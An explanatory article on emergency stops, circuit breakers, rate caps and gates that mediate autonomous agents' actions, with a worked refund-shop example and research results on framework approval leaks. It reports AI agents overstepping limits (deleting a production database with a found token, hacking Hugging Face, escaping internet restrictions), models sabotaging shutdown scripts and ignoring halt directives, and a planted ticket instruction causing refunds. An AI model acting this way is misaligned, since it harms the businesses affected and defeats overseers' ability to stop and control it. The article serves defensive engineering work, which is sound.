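# Kill switches, circuit breakers and rate caps for autonomous agents: the order of checks and fail-closed defaults

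## What emergency stops, circuit breakers and rate caps are

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions without a person approving each one. Emergency stops, circuit breakers and rate caps are controls that refuse some or all of those actions. An emergency stop refuses everything within its scope until someone lifts it. A circuit breaker shuts off one class of actions when a measurement, such as the number of errors, passes a limit. A rate cap limits how much the agent can do in an hour or a day. Engineers took these ideas from factory machines, house wiring and computer networks, where they also limit the harm from a fault that nobody has yet diagnosed.

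### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a surrounding program to carry out the model's requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

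In its simplest form, the loop has nothing between the model's request and the tool. The controls go in a gate, which is code outside the model that receives each proposed action (one tool call) and allows or refuses it. Each test inside the gate is a check, and an action proceeds only if it passes every check. The loop then has four steps: the model proposes an action, the gate checks it, the tool runs, and the result returns to the model. If the gate refuses the action, the tool never runs, and the model receives the refusal instead of a result.

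An online shop might have a customer-service agent with three tools, for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending email. A customer writes that a $40 lamp never arrived. The model proposes a lookup, the gate allows it, and the order record shows that the parcel was lost. The model then proposes a $40 refund, followed by an email to tell the customer. The lookup changes nothing, but the shop may struggle to recover the refund, and nobody can unsend the email. An action's commit point is the moment after which a tool can no longer withdraw the action's effect. A gate can prevent harm only before that point.

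The shop could instead rely only on writing its refund policy into the model's instructions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this arrangement in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using simulated airline customer service in which the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the written policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. They then added four fixed rules that check each call before it reaches a tool that changes records. The share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat with fresh random seeds gave almost the same gain.

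One rule, which blocks cancellations that the fare conditions do not permit, produced nearly all of the improvement. Another rule was right in only 5% of the cases it blocked. In a retail setting where the tools already enforced their own rules, the extra checks added little. With the newer gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that run yet. The newer model still attempted forbidden changes in 43 of 250 trials, which shows that an instruction in a prompt and a check in a gate are different kinds of protection.

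### The three controls

Once tripped, an emergency stop, or kill switch, blocks all actions in its scope, whatever their content. The scope may be one agent, one tool or every agent the organization runs. The stop can be tripped by a person or by a monitor, which is a program that watches the agent from outside. It then latches, meaning it stays on until an authorized person resets it, even if the cause has gone.

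A circuit breaker automatically refuses a class of actions after a measured signal crosses a threshold. The choice of signal determines which problems it can catch. As in electrical circuits, an open breaker blocks actions and a closed one lets them pass. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that maintain software running across many machines. Its breaker opens after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated policy refusals, or when a change does not improve the measurement that prompted it. The breaker then hands the incident to a human. Other breakers reset themselves by letting a trial action through after a wait.

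A rate cap limits how many actions an agent may take, or how much of some quantity it may use, in a given period. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives each agent separate budgets for tool calls, changes within a time window, model tokens (the units of text that a model processes and its provider bills for) and money. Once the count reaches the cap, the gate refuses every further action of the kind the cap covers, even sensible ones. The count resets to zero automatically when the period ends.

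### One runaway loop

Suppose the payment service refunds the $40 for the lamp but its confirmation gets lost, so the refund tool returns an error. The model treats the refund as failed and proposes it again every five seconds, with the same outcome each time, so the shop loses $480 a minute.

Suppose also that the breaker trips after five tool errors in a row, the cap allows 20 refunds an hour, and a staff member presses the emergency stop ten minutes after the trouble starts. These figures are invented. The table compares the loss when each control is the only one in place.

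| What goes wrong | Breaker alone | Cap alone | Stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money leaves, the tool returns an error, the model repeats the refund | $200 | $800 in each hour | $4,800 |
| Money leaves, the tool reports success, the model repeats the refund anyway | Does not trip | $800 in each hour | $4,800 |
| The model issues one mistaken refund of $4,000 | Does not trip | Does not bind | Comes too late |

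A circuit breaker responds much faster than an emergency stop or a rate cap, but it can only detect faults that show up in the signal it measures. A breaker that counts errors would have missed most of the failures that Reddy and colleagues recorded, because no tool reported an error. One that counts repeated refunds on the same order would trip in both versions of the loop, but only because its designer had anticipated that fault.

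The cap works whatever the cause, but it works poorly. It lets out the first 20 refunds each hour, then blocks honest customers until the next hour begins. Over an eight-hour night that comes to $6,400, though the shop can work out this worst case in advance. The stop also halts the lookups and emails and ends the problem permanently, neither of which the other two controls can do, but the shop's losses depend on how soon somebody notices.

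A rate cap suits an agent that sends too many messages. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation in which the evaluation firm Vals AI tested six AI assistants as they pursued a rail refund after the deadline had passed. Grok 4.7 sent 116 messages in the first simulated week and 187 within 15 days, while Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve weeks. A cap of ten emails a day would have refused at least 46 of Grok's messages in the first week and none of Opus's. The testers ran each model only once, so the figures are weak evidence of how either usually behaves. In the same test, Fable 5.1 emailed details about the passenger's unwell mother to five organisations. Any reasonable cap would allow five emails, so catching this disclosure requires a check on their content.

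The last row of the table also matches a real incident. The Indian Express reported in *‘No warning, no confirmation’* that a coding agent erased the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms, and all its backups in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had run into a credential mismatch, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to issue a deletion command. A rate cap would not have helped because a single command did the damage, and nine seconds is too short for a person to notice the problem and press a stop button.

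*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that rate limits in general reduce the impact of a compromised agent but cannot prevent a single high-impact action. That is true of limits on frequency. A cap on money, such as $500 an hour, would have blocked the $4,000 refund, as would a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order. A gate therefore also contains policy checks, which look at the content of an action and tend to be slower.

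### Fail open and fail closed

The stop, the breaker and the cap all depend on control state, the stored record of whether someone has set the stop, what the breaker last measured and how many refunds the agent has issued this hour. Eventually, a check will need that data when it is missing, out of date or corrupt. A check fails closed if it refuses the action when it cannot get a trustworthy answer, and fails open if it allows the action.

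Air brakes on a truck fail closed, meaning that a loss of pressure prevents the truck from moving. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a line splits and the pressure drops, springs apply them. A driver therefore cannot move a truck that has a serious leak. A fire door with an electric lock fails open. Current keeps it locked, and when the power fails, the lock releases so that people can get out.

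Engineers call both devices "fail-safe", so you can't tell from the term alone what a device will do when it fails. The safe state depends on the hazard. A truck is dangerous if it moves, while a door is dangerous if it stays locked when people need to escape a fire. If the concern were theft, the same door should stay locked in a power cut. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which addresses both fire and theft because people inside can leave through it in an emergency but nobody can enter from the street.

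If the refund agent's gate can't reach the refund counter, refusing the refund makes a customer wait, while allowing it leaves the shop with no idea how much it is paying out. Reddy and colleagues built their rules to fail open, so when a rule crashes, the program logs the error and lets the call through. This keeps bugs in the rules from blocking legitimate work. It is reasonable in a benchmark, where a wrongly blocked call lowers the score and a wrongly allowed one costs nobody any money. In the shop, a bug that crashed the refund check would let refunds through unchecked.

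### Where the terms come from

The emergency stop comes from machinery, where it halts a machine as fast as possible, even if that damages the machine. A panicking operator or a bystander must be able to use it. European Union law requires one on most types of machinery, and an international standard, ISO 13850, sets out how to design them. Safety engineers class the button as a complementary measure because it works only if a person recognises the danger and acts, whereas guards and interlocks prevent injury automatically. A hand-pressed stop for an agent has the same weakness. Current flows through the button's circuit while the machine runs, so a broken wire stops the machine. This design fails closed, but it occasionally stops the machine when there is no emergency.

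The principles for the gate come from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which matter throughout this subject. One is "fail-safe defaults", an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless someone has explicitly permitted it, rather than allowing everything that isn't forbidden. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something it should allow, so a user soon complains, whereas a bug in a mechanism that lists forbidden things tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

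The other principle is complete mediation. For Saltzer and Schroeder, it meant checking every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For an agent, it means that no action can take effect without passing the gate. They also warned designers to be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may since have changed. An agent that checks the emergency stop only once, at the start of a long task, relies on an old result in the same way. Current designs state the principle in much the same terms. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which defends agents against attacks that run up their costs, sends every model and tool call through a single gateway. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that approval steps in popular agent frameworks could pause one action while another in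 the same step went ahead.

In the early days of household electricity, people plugged in too many appliances and the wires in the walls grew hot enough to start fires. An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current before that happens. *Release It!* (Nygard, 2007) describes this history in a chapter that O'Reilly publishes online as *Circuit Breaker*, and the book popularised the same idea for software. In the standard account, from the article *Circuit Breaker* (2014) on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, the programmer wraps calls to a remote service in an object that counts failures. Once the count passes a threshold, the object returns an error immediately without making the call.

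That breaker protects a program from waiting on a broken service, and the service from more traffic than it can handle, so it makes sense to measure failed calls. In the shop, the calls that do the damage may be the ones that succeed, and a breaker copied unchanged from ordinary software will not react to them. The name "circuit breakers" also refers to a different technique, a training method that alters a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output.

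### The sequence of checks

Each refund the shop's agent proposes goes through the following checks in order. If any check rejects it, the sequence ends and the model receives the reason.

1. **Emergency stop:** has anyone set a stop that covers this agent or this tool?
2. **Circuit breaker:** is the breaker for refunds open?
3. **Rate cap:** would this refund take the agent past its limit for the period, in number or in money?
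4. **Policy rules:** do the order record and the shop's fixed rules permit this refund?
5. **Model judge:** does a second language model or a classifier, slower and costlier than a fixed rule, find the refund acceptable in its context?
6. **Tool:** the payment service pays the refund, and the result returns to the model.

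## Placing the checks where every action must pass

The sequence of checks protects the shop only if every refund goes through it. A developer can put a check in the model's prompt as an instruction, in the agent framework as a hook, or in a separate gate between the agent and the outside world. An agent framework is a software library that supplies the agent loop, and a hook is a function that the framework calls at a set moment, such as just before a tool runs. The gate is a separate program and, in the strictest setup, the only one with the payment service's credentials or a network route to that service.

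| Where the check sits | What it guarantees | How an action gets past it by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing, though it makes some behaviour more likely | The model overlooks it, or finishes the task first |
| Hook in the framework | The hook runs before the tool calls that the framework routes through it | A second call in the same step goes ahead, a restarted step repeats an action, or a cancelled tool keeps running |
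| Separate gate with the only credentials or route | No action takes effect unless the gate releases it | Another key or route exists that nobody listed |

### Asking the model to stop

A server can send an agent a request to leave, much as a website's robots.txt file lists pages that search engines should stay out of. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) defines a standard message for such requests and measures how often models obey it. The message carries one of four directives: *deny* (withdraw), *throttle* (slow down), *warn* (acknowledge the notice and carry on) or *halt* (stop a task already under way). The agent receives it through a channel it already reads, such as the login banner.

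Five models had to log in to a server and report how full its disk was. Each model made 20 attempts under each directive. Under *deny*, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of 20 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 11. Llama-3.3-70B mostly produced garbled output. It registered the banner in only three attempts and went ahead in all three.

The models told the directives apart, since none withdrew in the 176 attempts in which they saw *throttle* or *warn*. But *throttle* had no measurable effect on how many commands they ran. Gemini ran a single command in 19 of 20 attempts with the directive and in 19 of 20 without any message. There is little to slow down in a task that needs one command, so this result may not hold for longer work. Still, a model has no built-in measure of its own request rate, so a rate cap needs a counter outside the model.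 No model passed the *warn* notice on to its operator in 100 attempts.

Other text in the prompt can also outweigh the message. In a smaller run, GPT-4o withdrew in all five attempts, but when its prompt added that the server's owner had authorized the check, it went ahead in four out of five. That may be the right response to a genuine authorization, but the model's only evidence of the authorization is the prompt itself.

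*Halt* did worse than *deny*. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ran a server health check of about four commands and received the halt after the first or second. Neither model stopped in any of 40 attempts. Their final replies never mentioned the halt when it appeared at the end of a command's output. All 20 replies mentioned it when it arrived as a message in the conversation, but the models still ran two or three more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the halt in command output, stopped in 16 of 20 attempts. These are older models doing a short, harmless job, and a current model partway through a series of refunds might behave differently, so an operator would have to test each new model.

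Munirathinam then moved the decision to halt from the model into code. An interceptor in the agent loop scanned every tool result for the halt message and ended the loop when it found one. On a simulated task with six models, the interceptor stopped all 120 runs, compared with 28 of 120 when the models decided for themselves. The interceptor's perfect score follows from its design, because the model gets no further turn once the code finds the message. The interceptor has no effect on anything outside that loop.

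Researchers have found that models sometimes bypass stop mechanisms they can access, so an agent should not be able to change its own control state.

### What operators expect of a framework's stop controls

A hook works without the model's cooperation, but it depends on how the framework schedules its work. Agent frameworks commonly offer an approval step that pauses for a human decision, a way to cancel a run (one execution of the agent's task), and a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* sets out a four-clause "barrier contract" describing what an operator would expect of these controls. The clauses refer to gated actions, which are actions the operator has put behind a control.

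- **B1, approval:** none of the run's gated actions takes effect between the pause and the decision.
- **B2, rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
- **B3, resumption:** each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- **B4, cancellation and timeout:** once the caller has learned that the run has stopped, none of its further actions takes effect.

All four clauses apply at the commit point. For an email, that is when the tool hands it over for delivery, so a tool can keep composing the text after a stop without violating any clause.

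No framework promises the contract in these terms. Operators infer it from names such as "approval" and from documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing the execution of the graph (the whole network of steps), but in practice only one branch may pause. *Stop Means Stop* calls this a mismatch between expectation and behaviour, and leaves the maintainers to say which cases are bugs.

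### Four ways a refund escapes

Suppose the shop wants a person to approve both a $400 refund and the email announcing it, but the developer puts the approval step only in front of the refund. The model requests the refund and the email together. The framework starts both, pauses the refund until a staff member decides, and sends the email. The staff member rejects the refund, but the customer has already read that the money is on its way. This is a sibling leak, in which the pause covers only one of two calls made in the same step. The leak breaks B1, and the rejection comes too late to satisfy B2.

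A replayed action involves only one branch. The agent refunds $40 for the lost lamp and then, in the same step, asks a staff member to approve the email. When the approval arrives, the framework reruns the step from the beginning and the customer receives a second $40, which breaks B3.

Suppose a staff member cancels a run while the refund tool is still preparing the payment. The framework reports that the run has ended, but the tool is running in a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program, and nothing interrupts that thread. The refund goes out a few seconds later as a cancellation orphan.

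A timeout zombie can occur without human intervention. Suppose the developer gives the refund tool a ten-second timeout, but the payment takes twelve seconds. The framework reports a failure to the model after ten seconds, and the refund still goes through. Because the model received an error, it may propose the refund again. Like the orphan, the zombie breaks B4.

Actions that have passed the gate but not finished are in flight. Any stop can leave some of them half-finished, and the next section covers what to do with those.

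### How six frameworks behaved

To find out which frameworks allow these failures, *Stop Means Stop* ran small test programs that contained no language model. Each program builds the smallest workflow that could show one failure and replaces the tool with a line that writes to a log. The paper set the rule for what counts as a failure before running each program. Without a model, nothing varies from run to run, so each test gives a yes or a no. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

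| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
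| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Acts past the deadline, then reports the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks with an approval step let actions get past it, even though they use four different methods of scheduling work. CrewAI has no such step to get past, because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

The other columns show that designers can avoid some of these failures. Three frameworks save the results of finished work, so they do not repeat it when they resume. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not let developers set its time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, so they learn of the problem before the agent runs.

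Whether an operator can cancel a running tool can depend on how its code runs, which the operator never sees. LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK can interrupt a tool written as asynchronous Python code, which regularly hands control back to the framework, but not the same tool running in a worker thread. A programmer who rewrites the refund tool to run in a worker thread could therefore disable cancellation without changing the stop button. The tests covered particular releases, such as LangGraph 1.2.7, and later ones may behave differently.

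*Stop Means Stop* also measured how far the approval leak extends. It generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with three to eight units of work, one approval step and up to three actions. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. A LangGraph developer can therefore prevent much of the leak by giving the approval its own step. A faster human response would not help, because the leaked action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that delivers the decision.

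### How often real agents trigger the leak

The leak occurs only if a model requests two things at once or the developer has built parallel branches into the workflow. *Stop Means Stop* tested four models live on LangGraph, running each 300 times across three tasks known to provoke simultaneous requests. GPT-4o leaked an action in 133 runs, Llama-3.3-70B in 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26 and DeepSeek's chat model in none, for a total of 215 leaks in 1,200 runs. Whenever a model made the simultaneous request, the action ran during the pause. GPT-4o leaked at similar rates on LlamaIndex Workflows and LangGraph.js.

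These tasks were picked to expose the fault, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday use. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, GPT-4o and Claude often looked things up in parallel but tended to make changes one at a time. Neither model combined a change with a lookup in any of the 71 batches of tool calls that included a change. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of its 52 batches, while Claude never did. The framework would still let the second action through on such work, but the models seldom request it.

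That behavior depends on the task. When GPT-4o was given jobs that each needed two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. The shop's refund and email are such a pair. These pairs are common even in τ-bench, where 45 of the 115 retail tasks require at least two changes.

Hostile text can also cause this pattern. In another test, a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside some lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 of those runs, the refund was issued during the pause that was supposed to hold it.

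There is less evidence from actual deployments. *Stop Means Stop* collected 13 public bug reports, six about repeated work, two about cancellation and five about parallel approvals. None of the five approval reports describes an action that ran while someone was deciding on an approval. Such cases may be rare, or operators may not notice them, and these reports are not enough to tell which.

Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows that must survive crashes, solves part of the problem. It records each completed action and did not repeat any when the tests forced a restart. But a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval, and some actions still took effect after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal's documentation does not claim that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

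*Stop Means Stop* argues that any framework that runs actions in parallel but pauses only one of them has three options. It can make the other actions wait, which gives up the parallelism. It can let them take effect despite the pause. Or it can require every action to get permission, just before it commits, from a component that the step's own schedule does not control. τ-bench's own agent takes a crude version of the first option by discarding every tool call in a turn except the first.

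### Safety flags that stop nothing

A check can detect a problem in time and still have no effect. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, examined five agent frameworks and loop designs: Reflexion, ReAct, Tree-of-Thoughts, AutoGen and LangChain. In the arrangement Wang studied, a model reviews the agent's plan and can flag it as unsafe. By default the program logs the flag and continues, because the designers added the review to improve the agent's work and never gave it a way to stop the agent.

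Wang separates the chance that the review flags a bad plan, *p_d*, from the chance that the program then halts, *p_e*. The chance that the review stops a bad plan is *p_d* × *p_e*. If *p_e* is zero, a reviewer that flags 71% of bad plans, about the rate Wang measured, stops none of them, and raising that rate would not help.

Wang tested this by planting malicious steps in agents' plans and changing only what the program did when a reviewer raised a flag. When the program ignored flags, 48.3% of the attacks succeeded. When any flag ended the run, 10.8% succeeded, and on five commercial models the figure was 2% or less. Ending the run on any flag also halted 4 of 250 harmless tasks. This rule helped much less when the program could not parse the reviewer's verdict, which is why 47.3% of attacks on Grok-4 still succeeded on a separate benchmark, AgentDojo.

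The findings on AutoGen and LangChain come from reading the code of old releases and running simulations of their loops, so they may not describe current software. A builder can test a particular system by making the reviewer flag a harmless test refund and checking whether the refund still goes through. Some hooks also allow an action when they crash, a fault that a later section covers.

### A gate outside the framework

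*Stop Means Stop* proposes a repair called SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the agent framework. The developer puts a wrapper around each tool that changes something, and the wrapper requests a release from SoundGate before it performs the action. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python, or 42 of JavaScript, and required no change to the frameworks' code.

Each request contains an identifier for the run, a key that names the action, and a mark if the action needs approval. For the lamp, the key might be the word "refund" followed by the order number. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

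1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released an action with the same run and key, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

With this gate in place, the email announcing the $400 refund waits for a decision if the developer has marked it as needing approval. Lookups continue meanwhile because a hold applies to only one action. A held action waits indefinitely unless the developer adds a timer that rejects it after a set period. When the restarted step tries to refund the lamp again, the gate rejects the duplicate. It also rejects any release that a worker thread requests after a cancellation. In a repeat of the live test with every gated action routed through SoundGate, none of the 1,200 runs leaked.

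The key should stay the same when an action is retried and differ between actions on the same order. If the program generates a fresh key for every attempt, the gate cannot detect a repeat, and if the key contains only the order number, the gate will block the announcement email as a duplicate of the refund. A suitable key would have ended the runaway loop over the lamp after one $40 payment. However, when a released refund really fails, the gate also blocks the retry, and a person has to sort it out.

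### The last moment to refuse

A tool should request its release as close to the commit point as the code allows, so that a stop issued during preparation can still take effect. Suppose the refund tool spends eight seconds gathering records and then sends the payment request. A staff member who cancels in the third second is too late if the tool got its release at the start, but the cancellation works if the tool asks for release just before sending the payment request.

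A few actions may still take effect shortly after any stop, because SoundGate cannot cancel a refund that it has released and the payment service is already processing. The shop can estimate how many from the number of payment requests open at once and how long each takes.

Some services commit in stages. A card payment, for example, may first reserve the customer's money and later collect it. SoundGate treats each stage as a separate action with its own key. The developer decides which stage needs approval, normally the irreversible one. If a person approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the reservation stands until somebody cancels it.

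### Complete mediation in practice

SoundGate's guarantees depend on complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the gate. A wrapper alone ensures this only if developers remember to wrap every tool. If they miss one, it works normally but bypasses the gate without an error. *Stop Means Stop* provides a program that searches source code for unwrapped calls. It catches direct calls to known tools but misses calls constructed at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries.

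The operating system can enforce the rule more firmly. On Linux, a developer can confine the tools to a process whose only permitted network destination is the gate. A tool that the developer forgot to route through the gate then fails with a network error the first time it tries to reach an outside service, so the mistake is found during development rather than months later through an unchecked refund. Network rules do not cover shared files or shared memory, which a tool could use to pass instructions to another process, so those channels need separate restrictions.

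Control over credentials can also force every action through the checks. SoundGate only grants permission. The wrapped tool then makes the payment call itself, so its process still needs the payment key. In a stricter design, the gate holds the key and makes the call after its checks pass, so an agent that runs unexpected code has no key to pay with. This also works for a confined process, which cannot reach the payment service directly.

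The gate adds little delay. A request to SoundGate on the same machine took a median of 53 microseconds. In a trial on τ-bench's retail tasks, each change took about 1.1 milliseconds longer, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. The delay rises to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds if the gate saves each decision to disk before answering, which prevents a crash from erasing its record of released and cancelled work. SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes in the trial, but 20 is too few to show that it never blocks a legitimate change.

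SoundGate's formal verification covers only part of the system. Proofs show that a model of its decision logic never releases a rejected action or releases the same action twice. Tests compared the running program with that model over 12 million random operations and found no difference, which is strong evidence that the two match but not proof. The work also exposed two bugs that earlier testing had missed.

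The proofs do not cover the programming language's standard library, the network, the disk or the operating system. An operator might run several copies of the gate so that one crash does not halt every refund, but the proofs do not cover the software that keeps those copies in agreement either. They also assume that every tool requests a release and that whoever approves an action does so honestly. One independent researcher tested the frameworks and built the gate, so a repeat by someone else would be valuable evidence.

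### Listing every path to an effect

A gate covers only the paths its builder knows about. The documentation for an agent's tools lists the intended paths, so it is better to start from the effect and work backwards to the paths that can cause it.

1. Write down the effects that matter. For the shop, these are money leaving the account, email leaving the company and changes to order records.
2. For each effect, list every credential that can cause it. The payment service can show which keys may issue refunds, the mail provider which accounts may send, and the database which logins may write.
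3. For each credential, find every program that can use it. Then work out whether the agent can run that program, send it instructions or change the data it reads.
4. Close each path the agent does not need. Put the gate on the others, immediately before the commit point.
5. Record any path that stays open, with the reason and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

Plugins, tool servers and subagents can extend what an agent can do, just as tools can. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) warn that they can give an agent more abilities than its user expected. Their paper, *Agentao*, presents a design for software that authorizes an agent's actions on behalf of a host application. The table applies the procedure to refunds.

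| Path | How a refund could bypass the gate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, or any tool that runs code | A command contacts the payment service, while the gate receives only a request to run a command | Run commands in a process with no payment key and no route to the service |
| Subagent | The agent starts a second agent whose tools have no wrappers | Send its calls through the same gate, and make a stop on the parent cover it |
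| Queue | The agent adds a refund to a list, and another program pays it after the stop | Check again in the program that pays |
| Scheduled job | A nightly job pays every order marked "refund due", and the agent can edit orders | Put the gate in front of the job's payments |
| Direct credential | A settings file that the agent can read contains a payment key | Cancel the key and issue a new one to the gate alone |
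| Plugin or tool server | An update adds a refund tool that nobody has reviewed | Refuse any tool that is not on an approved list |

Queues and scheduled jobs are easy to overlook because the agent's own action seems harmless. When an agent marks an order "refund due", it changes one word in a database, and a scheduled job sends the money hours later, possibly after someone has pressed the emergency stop. A gate that checks only the database change runs long before the commit point, so the payment job has to check the emergency stop again before it sends the money.

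It is worth searching separately for direct credentials in settings files, environment variables, old scripts and the agent's stored conversations. The agent that erased PocketOS's database used a token it had found elsewhere in the system. Replacing broad keys with narrow ones helps even where the search finds nothing, because a key that can only read orders is much less dangerous to leave within reach than one that can also issue refunds.

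The shop can then compare the list with the payment service's log. Every refund in that log should match either a release in the gate's log or a refund that a staff member issued by hand. A refund that matches neither came through a path missing from the list. The comparison is easiest if the gate and the staff use different keys, and the shop needs to repeat it whenever someone adds a tool, a plugin or a scheduled job.

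## Building the emergency stop

An emergency stop can be as simple as a stored record that names a scope. The gate reads this record before every action. In the shop, the record might show that a staff member stopped the refund tool at 14:05 because one order was receiving repeated refunds. The harder part is deciding what the stop covers, who may set and lift it, how fast it works, and what happens to a refund that is halfway through.

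### Scope

| Scope | When the shop would use it | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | Refunds are repeating and nobody knows why | Lookups and emails |
| One agent | A customer has planted instructions in one agent's conversation | Every other agent |
| One agent and its subagents | The agent has passed parts of its task to agents that it started | Unrelated agents |
| The whole fleet | Several agents misbehave at once, or nobody can tell which is at fault | Staff working by hand |

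When staff can't tell which agent is at fault, they can stop the whole fleet and then release the agents they have cleared. If they stop suspects one at a time, the faulty agent may keep working until they reach it.

An emergency stop can single out only the users or agents that the system can tell apart. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains. The shop would have the same problem if all its agents shared one login. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises IT teams to give each agent workload its own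 identity so they can limit or revoke its access.

Each proposed action should carry the name of the tool and the identities of the agent and any agents above it. The gate compares those labels with the stop record when the action arrives. A stop that searches for an agent's current subagents and ends them one by one can miss a subagent that starts during the search.

Some groups of agents have no common parent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations gained access to the internet and to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a technical report, and the research firms METR and Redwood Research published an independent one covering July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).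 METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Stopping one of those agents would have left hundreds of others with the same information. An operator therefore needs a way to stop all agents that share something, such as a job, a credential or a model, and a way to stop a parent agent along with every subagent below it.

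### Who may press and who may reset

Pressing the stop should require less authority than resetting it, because a mistaken press makes some customers wait, while a mistaken reset can restart the losses. In the shop, any support worker or monitoring program might be able to stop the refund tool, but only a named manager who knows why it was stopped could reset it.

If the stop button is easy to press, a prankster or an attacker with a stolen staff login could shut down refunds. The shop can reduce that risk by recording and announcing every press and by letting only shift leaders stop the whole fleet. It shouldn't make people justify a press in advance, since a worker who expects an argument will wait for more evidence.

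Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A rule like this can still fail when the stop doesn't work as people expect. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models reached an external chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitor raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

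Responsibility is also unclear when a company buys an agent inside someone else's software. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should control the emergency stop. Each can have its own, as long as neither can lift a stop the other has set. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that some companies already add provisions resembling kill switches to their contracts with AI vendors.

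An agent may also stop itself, which is useful when it is unsure how to proceed. It should never be able to reset a stop, and it should not be able to stop other agents unless the operator has decided it needs that power.

### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, some older OpenAI models occasionally sabotaged the script that was due to shut them down, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*. An agent's credentials should therefore give it at most read access to the store that holds the stop record. The same restriction applies to anything that can change the record indirectly, including the dashboard, the settings files, the gate's code and the accounts of the people who may reset the stop. An agent that can send email can also ask a manager for a reset, so the manager should check the logs for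 the cause of the stop rather than rely on the agent's explanation.

OpenAI had to decide which layer of its own research systems should enforce a stop. In November 2026, it announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job from model output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. Each job obtains an identifier from Control Room when it starts.
2. The job sends that identifier with every request for model output.
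3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
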